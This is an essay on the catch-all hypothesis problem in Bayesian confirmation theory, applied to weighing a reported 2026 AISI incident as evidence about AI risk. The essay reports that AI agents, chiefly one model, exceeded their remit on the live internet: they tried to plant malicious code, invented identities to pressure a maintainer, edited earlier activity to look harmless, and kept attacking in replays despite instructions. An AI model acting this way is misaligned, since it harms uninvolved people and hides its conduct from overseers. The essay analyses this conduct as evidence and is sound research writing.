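# The catch-all hypothesis problem in assessing evidence about AI risk

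## Why Bayes's theorem needs the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false

The catch-all hypothesis is the claim that none of the explanations proposed so far for some evidence is true. The term comes from Bayesian confirmation theory, the branch of philosophy of science that uses probabilities to measure how far evidence supports a hypothesis. Statisticians and philosophers have argued over the catch-all since the 1960s, because the probability of any one theory depends on it and there is no agreed way to calculate with it. The same problem arises in judging how strongly an AI system's alarming behavior in a test supports a theory that such systems are dangerous. The result supports the theory only to the extent that it would be less likely if the theory were false than if it were true. But the theory could be false in many ways, including some that would make the result unsurprising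 and some that nobody has yet described.

A recent case shows the problem. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times with seven AI models working as agents, choosing their own actions over many steps. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. A human reviewer caught the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nine of the ten runs involved one model, Claude Mythos 5. Its developer, Anthropic, confirmed in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that the model went beyond its remit in nine of its 43 attempts.

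AISI suggested that the deception was a by-product of the agent's continued search for a way through a hard task. It also found that in a number of runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed within the limits of the exercise, and nobody had told it to leave real people alone. Yet the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real. Weighing the incident as evidence requires estimating how probable it would be under each of these explanations, and under explanations that nobody has offered.

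### The can-opener factory

The arithmetic is easiest to see in an example where every probability needed is known. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990), used a factory that makes 6,000 can openers a day. A new machine makes 5,000 of them, and 1 percent of its output is defective. An old machine makes the other 1,000, and 3 percent of those are defective. An inspector picks one can opener at random from the day's production and finds it defective. The problem is to find the probability that the new machine made it.

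Let H be the hypothesis that the new machine made this can opener, and E the evidence that it is defective. The prior, P(H), is the probability of the hypothesis before anyone takes the evidence into account. Here it is 5/6, the new machine's share of production. The posterior, P(H|E), is its probability afterwards, and this is what the inspector wants. To get from one to the other the inspector needs a likelihood, P(E|H), which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. In everyday English "likelihood" is just another word for probability, but in this literature it always means the probability of the evidence on some hypothesis, never the probability of the hypothesis itself. For the new machine it is 1/100. The inspector also needs the likelihood if the hypothesis is false, P(E|not-H), which is 3/100. Bayes's theorem combines them:

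P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / [P(H) × P(E|H) + P(not-H) × P(E|not-H)]

The numerator is 5/6 × 1/100, or 5/600. The denominator adds 1/6 × 3/100, or 3/600, to this, giving 8/600. The posterior is therefore 5/8. Counting gives the same answer, since the new machine makes 50 defective can openers a day and the old one makes 30, so 50 out of 80 come from the new machine.

The likelihood ratio separates the effect of the evidence from the prior odds. It is P(E|H) divided by the probability of the evidence on an alternative. Here the alternative is not-H, so the ratio is 1/100 divided by 3/100, or one third. Before the inspection, the odds on the new machine were five to one. Multiplying by one third gives odds of five to three, which is again a probability of 5/8. A ratio above one raises the probability of H and a ratio below one lowers it, so the defect counts against the new machine. The new machine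 is still the more probable source because it makes so many more can openers.

If only one in a thousand of the old machine's can openers were defective, the prior would still be 5/6 and P(E|H) would still be 1/100, but the likelihood ratio would rise from one third to ten. On a typical day there would be 50 defective can openers from the new machine and one from the old, so the posterior would be 50/51, about 98 percent. The defect that counted against H before would now count strongly for it. The new machine's low defect rate therefore doesn't determine by itself whether a defect is evidence for or against H.

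Salmon pointed out that the two priors must add up to one, so anyone who knows P(H) also knows P(not-H). But P(E|not-H) can't be worked out from P(E|H), so it needs a separate source. In the factory example, that source is the old machine's record, because anything not made by the new machine was made by the old one.

### When the list of theories is incomplete

Many hypotheses have more than one rival. For a list of hypotheses H1, H2 and so on up to Hk, the theorem becomes:

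P(H1|E) = P(H1) × P(E|H1) / [P(H1) × P(E|H1) + P(H2) × P(E|H2) + … + P(Hk) × P(E|Hk)]

No two hypotheses on the list can be true together, and at least one of them must be true. When the hypotheses correspond to machines in a factory, the manager can check the second condition by counting the machines. If someone leaves a machine off the list, the formula still yields a set of posteriors, and there is no sign of the mistake in the arithmetic.

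*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) describes a food inspector who wants to know whether a restaurant takes the required precautions against food poisoning. The inspector assumes that a dish has a 1 percent chance of carrying salmonella if the kitchen takes the precautions and a 20 percent chance if it does not. The inspector tests five dishes with strips assumed to be perfect, and all five results are positive. If the dishes are independent of one another, this result has a probability of one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and one in 3,125 for a careless one, a likelihood ratio of 3.2 million to one against the careful kitchen. With equal priors and only these two hypotheses, the inspector would be almost certain that the kitchen is careless. But five positives out of five would be strange even for a careless kitchen, which prompts the inspector to think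 of a third hypothesis, that the strips are contaminated and every test comes out positive whatever is in the food. On that hypothesis, the probability of the evidence is one. The ratio of 3.2 million to one correctly compares the first two hypotheses, but it does not take the third into account.

Scientists assessing a theory are nearly always in the inspector's position. Salmon's example was the dispute over the nature of light. The particle theory explained sharp shadows and the passage of light through empty space. The wave theory explained diffraction, the spreading of light around edges, and, in its nineteenth-century form, polarisation. Physicists could treat the two theories as mutually exclusive, but they could not be sure that one of them was true. The pair therefore did not cover every possibility, and the list form of the theorem did not apply.

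The physicist David Brewster, who held to the particle theory, had already argued in 1831 that the wave theory could not explain the dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight that has passed through certain gases. At each line, the gas blocks light of one precise wavelength but lets through light of almost the same wavelength on either side. The particle theory could not explain this either. Physicists later traced the lines to the structure of atoms, and the problem of why atoms are stable helped to overturn classical physics around 1900. With hindsight, as Salmon remarked, the evidence favoured a hypothesis that neither side had considered.

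The catch-all completes such a list by claiming that none of the named hypotheses is true. Adding it to the wave and particle theories gives three hypotheses, exactly one of which must be true, so Bayes's theorem applies again. The catch-all covers both theories that people have stated but left off the list because they do not take them seriously, and unconceived alternatives, which are possible explanations that nobody has yet formulated. Titelbaum (2022), in *The Problem of the Priors and Alternatives to Bayesianism*, applied the word to all of not-H, including the named rivals, but here it has the narrower sense.

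The statistician George Barnard objected, in a discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), that nobody can list all the possible hypotheses. Leonard Savage replied that one can always add "something else" at the end. The philosopher Abner Shimony named this addition the catch-all and built it into an account of scientific reasoning in 1970. Twenty years later Salmon judged its likelihood impossible to estimate and looked for a way to choose between theories without it.

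### The short form of the theorem

Textbooks often print Bayes's theorem in a form that makes no mention of alternatives:

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E)

In the factory, this form of the theorem avoids the need for the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false, since it uses only the overall probability of the evidence, P(E). An inspector who knew nothing about the old machine could check the day's output, find 80 defective can openers among 6,000, and put P(E) at 80/6,000. Dividing 5/600 by that figure again gives 5/8.

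Theories about the world do not come in batches that we can count, so we have to calculate P(E), the denominator in the first form of the theorem, from its parts: P(E) = P(H) × P(E|H) + P(not-H) × P(E|not-H). Suppose a physicist gives the wave theory a prior of 0.4, and the theory entails some observation. P(E) is then at least 0.4, and how far above 0.4 it lies depends only on how probable the observation would be if the wave theory were false. The posterior can be anywhere from 1, if the observation would then be impossible (P(E) = 0.4), to 0.4, if it would then be certain (P(E) = 1). The physicist cannot choose a value in this range without a view on P(E|not-H).

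Salmon considered whether one could instead treat P(E) as an objective frequency, and used an experiment to show why this fails. Light shining on a small disc or ball casts a shadow with a bright spot at its centre, which the wave theory entails and which astonishes people who have never seen it. If the wave theory is true, the spot appears every time someone sets up the experiment, whatever anyone believes about light, so its frequency is one. But if P(E) and P(E|H) are both one, the posterior equals the prior, and the spot would not support the theory at all. P(E) must therefore express how strongly somebody expects the evidence. Someone who has never heard of the wave theory may well give the spot a very low probability, but anyone using the theorem to assess the theory has heard of it, and has to consider how strongly to expect the spot if the theory is true and how strongly if it is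 false.

A tester of AI systems is in no better position. AISI's 10 runs in 122 are a frequency, but that frequency is part of what needs explaining. P(E) is the probability, judged before anyone knows which theory of AI behaviour is true, that the exercise would produce a finding like this. It cannot be estimated by counting cases, because there are no other AI industries to observe. Titelbaum used general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, to make the general point that replacing P(E) with P(E|not-H) may help little. It is unclear what experimental results to expect if one supposes only that the theory is false.

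### Three hypotheses about AI misconduct

The argument from here on uses one running example, with three hypotheses:

- H: AI systems trained by present methods acquire aims that conflict with their developers' and act on them more as they grow more capable.
- R, the named rival: serious misconduct comes from particular faults in training or set-up which engineers find and repair.
- C, the catch-all: neither H nor R is true.

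H and R exclude each other if R is a claim about serious misconduct in general. Someone accepts H and rejects R if they think that a few incidents come from repairable faults but the rest come from conflicting aims that grow more dangerous with capability. Both can also be false. For instance, misconduct might come from faults that engineers never find, yet become no more common as systems improve. C includes that possibility and others that nobody has described.

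Let E be AISI's finding. The list form of the theorem then reads:

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / [P(H) × P(E|H) + P(R) × P(E|R) + P(C) × P(E|C)]

The likelihoods on H and R are themselves matters of judgement. AISI concluded that the agent was trying to complete the task it had been set, and people may disagree about whether finishing a task by forbidden means shows a conflicting aim. In a follow-up inquiry, AISI (2026) treated respecting limits as part of acting as intended, and on that view the incident fits H fairly well. The misconfigured prompts fit R, though less well in the runs where the agent had proper instructions. Salmon found a similar problem in the history of astronomy. If the Earth travels round the Sun, the nearer stars should seem to shift over the year, but the best observers of the sixteenth century saw no shift. The probability of seeing no shift if Copernicus's theory was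 true depended on how far away the stars are, which nobody could then measure. Astronomers could still add an assumption about the distance and argue about whether it was plausible, and someone defending H or R can do the same with assumptions about how training works.

They have nothing comparable to argue from when estimating the remaining likelihood, P(E|C), which we will call x. Wenmackers and Romeijn identify a hypothesis, for the purposes of Bayes's theorem, by the probabilities it gives to possible observations, but the catch-all's only content is that the named hypotheses are false. Some theories within it would make AISI's finding certain, while others would make it very improbable. The value of x is the average of these probabilities across all the theories, weighted by how probable each theory is if C is true, so knowing that a few of them fit the evidence perfectly is not enough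 to determine x. Salmon thought that estimating it would require guessing the future history of science.

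## How unlisted alternatives change the weight of evidence

Nobody can say what x is, but it is a probability, so it must lie between 0 and 1. In some cases, varying x across that range barely changes the conclusion, but in others, different values of x can turn evidence for H into evidence against it.

### The evidence from the July 2026 test

Anthropic described the task in the AISI test as retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The test ran with internet access and without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic builds into its general-release models. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in the ten runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code that Mythos 5 had submitted to the open-source project, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

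AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the incident on 23 October 2026. In AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), researchers replayed the incident in a simulated environment. When a long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, the software condenses the work so far into a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers edited the summary to add up to 16 indications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although when asked directly it usually said that the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 samples.

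Järviniemi and colleagues suggested that Mythos 5 uses a form of motivated reasoning. They found 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. Training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They also suggested that the training meant to keep the model within its limits may carry over less well to long, hard tasks than to direct questions. They called their evidence for these causes relatively indirect, because they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

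Either explanation could be true under any of the three hypotheses. A bias towards finishing the task regardless of the consequences fits H if it is a conflicting aim and gets stronger as models improve. It fits R if engineers find its source in the training process and remove it. If it persists but gets no stronger, H and R are both false, and it fits C. The October reports describe the incident in detail, but they don't establish how likely it was under each hypothesis.

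One of the invalid arguments is a small example of how omitting an alternative distorts the weight of evidence. The project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and Mythos 5 often inferred from it that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the designers of the exercise. But many human programmers use AI assistants and keep such a file. As Järviniemi and colleagues pointed out, a planted agent and a human who uses AI explain the file equally well, so it does not help to tell them apart (the likelihood ratio is one). The file looks like strong evidence only if one omits the human who uses AI and compares the planted agent with a programmer who never does.

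### Splitting the alternatives into a named rival and a remainder

All the probabilities from here on are illustrative, chosen to show how the quantities depend on one another. Nobody has measured how probable the incident would be under H, R or C, and AISI said it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

If H is false, then either R or C is true. Let c be the catch-all's share of not-H:

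c = P(C) / [P(R) + P(C)]

The named rival has the remaining share, 1 − c. The probability of the evidence if H is false is the average of its probabilities under R and C, weighted by these shares:

P(E|not-H) = (1 − c) × P(E|R) + c × x

Suppose the priors are 0.2 for H, 0.6 for R and 0.2 for C. The catch-all then accounts for a quarter of the probability of not-H, so c is 0.25. Suppose also that the incident has a probability of 0.5 if H is true and 0.1 if R is true. The formula gives P(E|not-H) = 0.075 + 0.25x.

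If x is 0, P(E|not-H) is 0.075. The likelihood ratio of H against not-H is then 0.5/0.075, or about 6.7, and the posterior of H is 0.63. If x is 1, P(E|not-H) is 0.325, the ratio falls to about 1.5 and the posterior to 0.28. H can therefore end up either more probable than not or probably false, depending on x, even though the incident, the priors and the likelihoods on both named hypotheses are the same.

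Leaving the catch-all off the list gives the same posterior as setting x = 0, which treats the incident as impossible under every unlisted theory. With only H and R, the priors 0.2 and 0.6 become 0.25 and 0.75 so that they add up to one. The incident is five times as probable on H as on R, so the odds of H to R rise from 1:3 to 5:3, and the posterior for H is 0.63.

At the other end of the range, H rises from 0.20 to 0.28, while the catch-all rises from 0.20 to 0.56. H rises only because R falls from 0.60 to 0.17. The evidence does support H in this case, but it supports the catch-all much more strongly.

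Some of this range would disappear if we knew which theories the catch-all contains. *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods* (Halpern and Pucella, 2014) studies hypotheses that do not fix a single probability for the evidence. In the paper's example, Bob has a fair coin, and Alice has a double-headed coin and one that lands heads three times out of four. Alice picks one of her two coins. A third person then chooses between Alice's coin and Bob's, tosses it, and gets heads. If the coin is Alice's, the probability of heads is either 1 or 3/4, depending on which one she picked. Given even prior odds between Alice's coin and Bob's, the posterior probability that the coin is Alice's is 2/3 in the first case and 3/5 in the second.

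The range is narrow because we know both of Alice's coins. Likewise, x has to lie between the lowest and highest probability that any theory in the catch-all gives to the evidence. But nobody has a list of those theories, so we have no grounds for a range narrower than 0 to 1.

### When the evidence could count against H

With the priors above, the incident supports H at every value of x, and only the strength of the support is in doubt. If the catch-all has a larger prior, it can also be unclear whether the incident supports H or counts against it. Suppose the priors are 0.2 for H, 0.4 for R and 0.4 for C. The catch-all then makes up half of not-H, so P(E|not-H) = 0.05 + 0.5x. The table compares the two cases.

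| x | Likelihood ratio if c = 0.25 | Posterior of H | Likelihood ratio if c = 0.5 | Posterior of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 0.63 | 10 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 3.6 | 0.48 | 2.9 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.38 | 1.7 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 1.9 | 0.32 | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.29 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.19 |

With the larger catch-all, the ratio is one when x is 0.9, so the incident is not evidence for or against H. When x is above 0.9, the incident counts against H, even though it is still five times as probable under H as under R.

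The ratio always falls as x rises, so to find out whether support for H is safe we need only check the worst case, x = 1. The evidence still supports H there if

P(E|H) > (1 − c) × P(E|R) + c

Solving for c gives the condition

c < [P(E|H) − P(E|R)] / [1 − P(E|R)]

With likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. A catch-all that makes up a quarter of not-H is below this threshold, and one that makes up half is above it. Using the condition therefore requires at least a rough upper bound on c, and whether we can estimate what we have failed to think of is a separate, hard question.

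The limit on c can never be higher than P(E|H), however improbable R makes the evidence. If R made the incident impossible, the limit would rise only from 0.44 to 0.5. So when H gives the evidence a low probability, even a small catch-all can leave open whether the evidence supports H. Suppose a finding has a probability of 0.01 on H and 0.001 on R. It favours H over R by ten to one, twice the ratio in the running example, but the limit on c is about 0.009, so a catch-all with only 1 percent of not-H is enough.

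### When a tiny catch-all cannot be ignored

Ignoring the catch-all can cause more than a small error, even when the named theories have nearly all the prior probability. The philosophers Fitelson and Thomason (2008) showed this in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*. They wrote that users of Bayes's theorem often assume the error will be small without arguing for it.

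A theory with a tiny prior can add only a tiny amount to P(E|not-H), because no theory can give the evidence a probability above one. But the posterior depends on the ratio of P(E|H) to P(E|not-H), and a tiny addition can change that ratio enormously if both probabilities are already tiny.

The main example is an urn of 10^15 balls whose contents are decided by tossing a fair coin. If the first toss lands heads, theory A is true, and every ball is marked A except one, which is marked Z. If heads first comes up on the second toss, theory B is true, and every ball is marked B except one, which is marked Z. This continues through the alphabet to theory Z, which is true if heads first comes up on the 26th toss, and then every ball is marked Z. If all 26 tosses land tails, the process starts again. Theory A therefore has a prior of about a half, and theory Z has a prior of about one in 67 million.

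Someone draws a ball at random and it has a Z on it. On theories A to Y this had a probability of one in 10^15, and on theory Z it was certain. Multiplying priors by likelihoods gives 0.5 × 10^-15 for theory A and about 1.5 × 10^-8 for theory Z. Theory Z is now almost certainly true, and the posterior of theory A has fallen from a half to about three in a hundred million. (Fitelson and Thomason print a figure ten times larger, but their own numbers give this one.)

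Suppose someone had left out the three least probable theories, X, Y and Z, whose priors add up to about one in ten million. The Z ball was equally improbable on all the remaining theories, so drawing it leaves the probability of theory A at a half. The omission changed P(E|not-A) by only about three parts in a hundred million, but it made the posterior wrong by a factor of more than ten million.

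In the urn example, somebody knew about theory Z and judged it too improbable to include. Fitelson and Thomason also gave an example with a theory that nobody had mentioned. Suppose the prior probability that the Earth is roughly a sphere is 0.999999, and every photograph and measurement from space then shows a tetrahedron, a solid with four corners. They gave the tetrahedral theory a prior of one in ten million. On their figures, the posterior probability of a spherical Earth drops to about one in a thousand, but it is 0.99999 if the calculation omits the tetrahedral theory.

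They concluded that one may ignore very improbable theories only if it is certain that no unknown theory makes the evidence very probable, or if at least one of the named theories already makes the evidence reasonably probable. They suspected that neither condition has often been met in the history of science.

The running example shows why the second situation is safe. The catch-all contributes P(C) × x to the denominator of Bayes's theorem, which cannot be more than P(C). Its effect is therefore negligible when P(C) is small compared with the contribution of the named hypotheses. With priors of 0.2 for H, 0.799 for R and 0.001 for C, and likelihoods still 0.5 and 0.1, the named hypotheses contribute about 0.18 and the catch-all at most 0.001, so the posterior of H lies between 0.553 and 0.556 whatever x is. If both likelihoods are divided by ten thousand, the evidence still favours H over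 R by five to one, but the named hypotheses contribute only about 0.000018. The posterior of H is then 0.56 if x is 0, but 0.01 if x is 1.

The AISI incident's place among these cases depends on how strongly the named hypotheses predicted it. AISI wrote that it had not anticipated the extent and severity of the behaviour. This suggests the incident was improbable under the theories its staff were using, though someone who already accepted H might have been less surprised.

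The weight of the evidence also depends on how finely we describe it. "An agent acted against real people to finish its task" may be fairly probable on H, while the exact sequence of messages and accounts is extremely improbable on any hypothesis. Most of that detail cancels out because it lowers every likelihood by about the same factor. A detail matters only if some theory predicts it much better than the others do. The one-sidedness of Mythos 5's invalid arguments is such a detail. Random reasoning errors would probably have favoured finishing the task in some cases and stopping in others, whereas a bias towards finishing would produce errors that all favour finishing.

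### Why repeated results cannot simply be multiplied

If two theories each give every result a definite probability, and the results are independent under both, the ratios from repeated tests can be multiplied. Two results that each favour H by five to one then favour it by twenty-five to one together. In the salmonella case, five positive dishes multiplied up in this way to a ratio of millions to one. But not-H is a mixture of theories, and probabilities under a mixture do not multiply, so more testing may not make the value of x irrelevant.

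Suppose a catch-all contains just two theories, which are equally probable. On the first, an AI system misbehaves in nine tests out of ten, and on the second, in one out of ten. The probability of misconduct in a single test is the average of 0.9 and 0.1, which is 0.5. The probability of misconduct in both of two tests is 0.41, the average of 0.81 on the first theory and 0.01 on the second. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 would give only 0.25, which is too low because whichever theory is true applies to both tests.

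One case of misconduct makes another more probable because it is evidence for the theory that predicts frequent misconduct. After the first case, that theory has a probability of 0.9 within the catch-all, and the probability of misconduct in the next test rises from 0.5 to 0.82.

This can reverse the verdict of a whole series of tests. Suppose that H gives misconduct a probability of 0.8 in each test, independently, and that not-H consists of these two theories. One case of misconduct favours H by 0.8 to 0.5, a ratio of 1.6. After ten cases in a row, the correct ratio is 0.8^10 (0.107) divided by the average of 0.9^10 and 0.1^10 (0.174), which is 0.62, whereas multiplying the single-case ratios would give about 110. The series therefore counts against H, because one of the theories in the catch-all predicts unbroken misconduct better than H does. The same caution applies if H itself comes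 in several versions that give the results different probabilities.

Halpern and Pucella gave the example of a robot that measures its distance from a wall with a sensor from one of two factories, one of which makes more reliable sensors. Because the same sensor takes all the readings, the robot has to interpret them all using the same factory's error rates. It cannot treat each reading as if it came from a new sensor of unknown origin.

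Mythos 5's nine runs with unsanctioned actions are in the same position. They all involved one model from one training process, so whatever explains the misconduct in one run probably explains much of it in the others. Some runs also affected others directly. AISI found that one agent had left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts and other material, and that later agents found and used them. It described the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours rather than separate incidents. Treating them as 19 independent results, or even nine, would greatly exaggerate their weight.

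### A ceiling on the likelihood ratio

Even if we do the calculation correctly, there may be a limit to what more evidence of the same kind can achieve. Suppose that some of the theories in not-H predict the evidence at least as well as H does, and let w be their share of not-H before any evidence comes in. These theories alone contribute at least w × P(E|H) to P(E|not-H), and the other theories cannot contribute less than zero. So

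P(E|not-H) ≥ w × P(E|H)

and therefore

P(E|H) / P(E|not-H) ≤ 1/w

The proof holds whether E is one test or ten thousand, as long as the theories with share w predict the whole series as well as H does. If w is 0.05, the ratio is at most 20. With a prior of 0.2, the odds on H start at one to four and can rise to at most five to one, a posterior of 0.83.

The table shows how soon a series of tests reaches this limit. In each test, the probability of misconduct is 0.5 if H is true and 0.1 if R is true. The middle columns assume that R is the only alternative to H. The right-hand columns assume that 5 percent of the probability of not-H belongs to a theory that makes the same predictions as H, and the other 95 percent to theories that make the same predictions as R.

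| Cases of misconduct in a row | Ratio, R only | Posterior of H | Ratio, 5 percent matches H | Posterior of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.86 | 11.4 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 125 | 0.97 | 17.4 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 625 | 0.994 | 19.4 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 0.999 | 19.9 | 0.83 |

After one test the two calculations nearly agree, so it is easy to overlook a matching theory with a small prior. After five tests they give quite different probabilities that H is false. The tests have nearly eliminated R, but they can't distinguish H from the matching theory. H had a prior of 0.2 and the matching theory had a prior of 0.04, so H remains five times as probable as the matching theory however many tests follow.

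The ceiling is permanent only if the match is exact. If the theory gave each case of misconduct a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.5, the ratio would keep rising slowly and reach about 165 after 20 cases in a row.

One theory that might explain results like AISI's as well as H does is that models have a bias towards finishing the task, which persists but gets no stronger. This bias would produce the forbidden actions, and also the one-sided arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found. More tests of the same model on similar tasks would not separate this theory from H, because the two differ in what they predict as systems become more capable. Comparing models of different capability could separate them, but some systems in the replays with newer models suspected that they were being tested, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Testers can design such a comparison only because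 someone has stated the theory, and they do not know which test would distinguish H from a matching theory that nobody has thought of.

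## Comparing named theories only

Salmon responded to the catch-all problem by asking only which of two named theories is more probable, not how probable each one is. This comparison does not depend on x. Some statisticians and philosophers, called likelihoodists, also leave out the priors. Both approaches give a definite result where a full Bayesian calculation can't, but neither shows whether the better of the two theories is any good.

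### A hypothesis only in name

Salmon accepted that Bayes's theorem needs a likelihood for the catch-all, but objected that the catch-all is a hypothesis only in name. A physicist can work out from the wave theory of light what to expect in an experiment. The catch-all is a long "or" statement, true if any one of the unlisted theories is true. Those theories include the ones that will one day solve the present puzzles of science. Some of them entail the puzzling evidence, and so give it a probability of one. But nobody knows which theories these are, or how much of the catch-all's probability belongs to them, and finding out would require knowing the future history of science.

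Nineteenth-century physicists asked how probable a phenomenon was if the wave theory of light was true and how probable it was if the particle theory was true, but they did not seriously consider how probable it would be if both were false. Salmon thought leaving out that third possibility was tempting but illegitimate for anyone who wants the probability of either theory.

His proposed solution started from a claim by Thomas Kuhn, the author of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Kuhn held that scientists always judge theories against each other, and don't completely abandon an old theory until they have a rival to put in its place. If Kuhn was right, scientists need to know only how the posteriors of two theories compare, not the value of either one. The catch-all is never one of the two, because it is not a real theory.

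### Dividing one theorem by the other

With the three hypotheses of the running example, Bayes's theorem for H is

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / [P(H) × P(E|H) + P(R) × P(E|R) + P(C) × x]

and for R it is

P(R|E) = P(R) × P(E|R) / [P(H) × P(E|H) + P(R) × P(E|R) + P(C) × x]

The two denominators are the same, since each is P(E) written out in full. As long as neither numerator is zero, we can divide the first equation by the second, and the denominators cancel:

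P(H|E) / P(R|E) = [P(H) / P(R)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|R)]

The catch-all appeared only in the denominators, so it cancels out. Salmon (1990) pointed out in *The Appraisal of Theories* that its prior disappears along with its likelihood. The priors of H and R depend on how much probability we set aside for the catch-all, but their ratio need not. For example, priors of 0.2 and 0.6 give odds of 1:3, and so do priors of 0.02 and 0.06.

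The equation implies that someone who preferred R before the evidence should switch to H if the likelihood ratio of H to R is greater than the prior odds of R to H. In the running example, the likelihood ratio is five and the prior odds are three to one, so the July 2026 incident is enough to reverse the preference. The odds of H to R go from 1:3 to 5:3, and the table shows that this happens whatever x is.

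| x | Posterior of H | Posterior of R | Posterior of C | Odds of H to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 5:3 |
| 0.5 | 0.385 | 0.231 | 0.385 | 5:3 |
| 1 | 0.278 | 0.167 | 0.556 | 5:3 |

Somebody who knows only that the odds are 5:3 can't tell which row they are in.

Salmon drew two further consequences. If both theories entail the evidence, the likelihood ratio is one, so the evidence cannot change anyone's preference between them. If the likelihoods diverge as results accumulate, the priors soon stop mattering. For example, if someone initially thinks a fair coin is ten times as probable as a coin that lands heads 63 percent of the time, 63 heads in 100 tosses give a likelihood ratio of about 31 to one for the biased coin, which makes the odds about three to one in its favour. If the proportion stays the same over 500 tosses, the ratio is about 27 million to one, and the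 initial preference for the fair coin makes no practical difference.

### Plausible scenarios

The division removes the likelihood on the catch-all but leaves the likelihoods on the named theories, which can also be unclear. Salmon dealt with these by using what he called plausible scenarios. A scenario is an extra assumption that, when added to a theory, makes the evidence probable or even certain. People can then debate whether the assumption is believable.

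Salmon's main example was the missing yearly shift of the stars. Let T be Copernicus's theory, E the absence of any visible shift (astronomers call the shift parallax), and A the assumption that even the nearest stars are too far away for anyone to see it. If T and A are both true, E is certain. If T is true and A is false, E is impossible. So

P(E|T) = P(A|T) × 1 + P(not-A|T) × 0 = P(A|T)

The unclear likelihood is now the probability that the stars are that far away if Copernicus is right. Astronomers could argue about that probability, and at the time most would have put it low. The distances were almost unimaginable, the only reason to believe in them was that they saved the theory, and Christians did not like to think of heaven as so remote. But the assumption was true, and astronomers detected the shift in the nineteenth century.

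The swap is exact here because the evidence is impossible without the assumption. More often, the evidence could also arise in other ways under the theory, so a single scenario sets only a lower limit on the likelihood. Salmon therefore compared each theory together with its scenario. If each combination entails the evidence, both likelihoods are 1, and the posterior odds of the two combinations equal their prior odds.

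Salmon gave the extinction of the dinosaurs as a modern case. In 1979 researchers found an unusually high concentration of iridium near Gubbio in Italy, at the boundary in the rock that marks the extinction. Some scientists proposed that an asteroid or comet had hit the Earth, while others blamed massive volcanic activity, and both sides built scenarios to fit the finding. Salmon thought scientists should then look for an observation that one scenario entails and the other rules out, rather than stop at judging which is more plausible.

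The figures in the running example can be read in the same way. Suppose that, if R is true, there is a one in ten chance that some repairable fault in training made the model pursue its task at any cost, and that the incident would certainly happen with this fault and could not happen without it. Then P(E|R) is 0.1, the figure used so far. A critic who thinks 0.1 is too low can argue about how common such faults are, but nobody can argue about the value of x in this way.

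### Leaving out the priors as well

Likelihoodists keep only the last factor in Salmon's equation. They hold that evidence favours H over R if it is more probable on H than on R, and that the likelihood ratio measures how strongly. The best-known defenders of this position are the statisticians A. W. F. Edwards and Richard Royall and the philosopher Elliott Sober. The position is attractive because likelihoods don't require a complete list of hypotheses, whereas probabilities do because they must add up to one. Barnard made this point against Savage in the exchange reprinted in *G.A. Barnard* (2015).

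A likelihoodist can therefore assert that the incident favours H over R by five to one, and people with different priors can agree. A follower of Salmon can also say which theory is now more probable, but only relative to somebody's priors. If the prior odds of H to R are 1:3, they become 5:3 and H is now more probable, but if they are 1:10, they become 1:2 and R is still more probable. Neither approach allows the claim that H is probably true, or even that the incident raised the probability of H. With a large catch-all and a high x, that probability can fall while H gains on R.

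The philosopher Deborah Mayo has criticised both approaches since the 1990s. *Severe Testing* (Mayo 2025) discusses a guarantee that likelihoodists offer against misleading evidence. If R is true, the probability of getting evidence that favours H over R by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k. For a factor of five, the probability is at most one in five. This is because every such result is at least k times as probable on H as on R. The probabilities of all these results on H add up to at most one, so their probabilities on R add up to at most 1/k.

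Mayo points out that the guarantee holds only if one of the two hypotheses is true, each gives the evidence a definite probability, and both were fixed in advance. When the catch-all is true, there is no such limit. An unlisted theory might give an incident like AISI's a probability of 0.9. If that theory is true, there is a 90 percent chance of evidence that favours H over R by five to one, even though H is false. Mayo reports that three early likelihoodists, Ian Hacking, George Barnard and Allan Birnbaum, had all given up the view by about 1972, mainly because likelihood ratios allow no control over the probability of error outside this special case.

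### When all the named theories are poor

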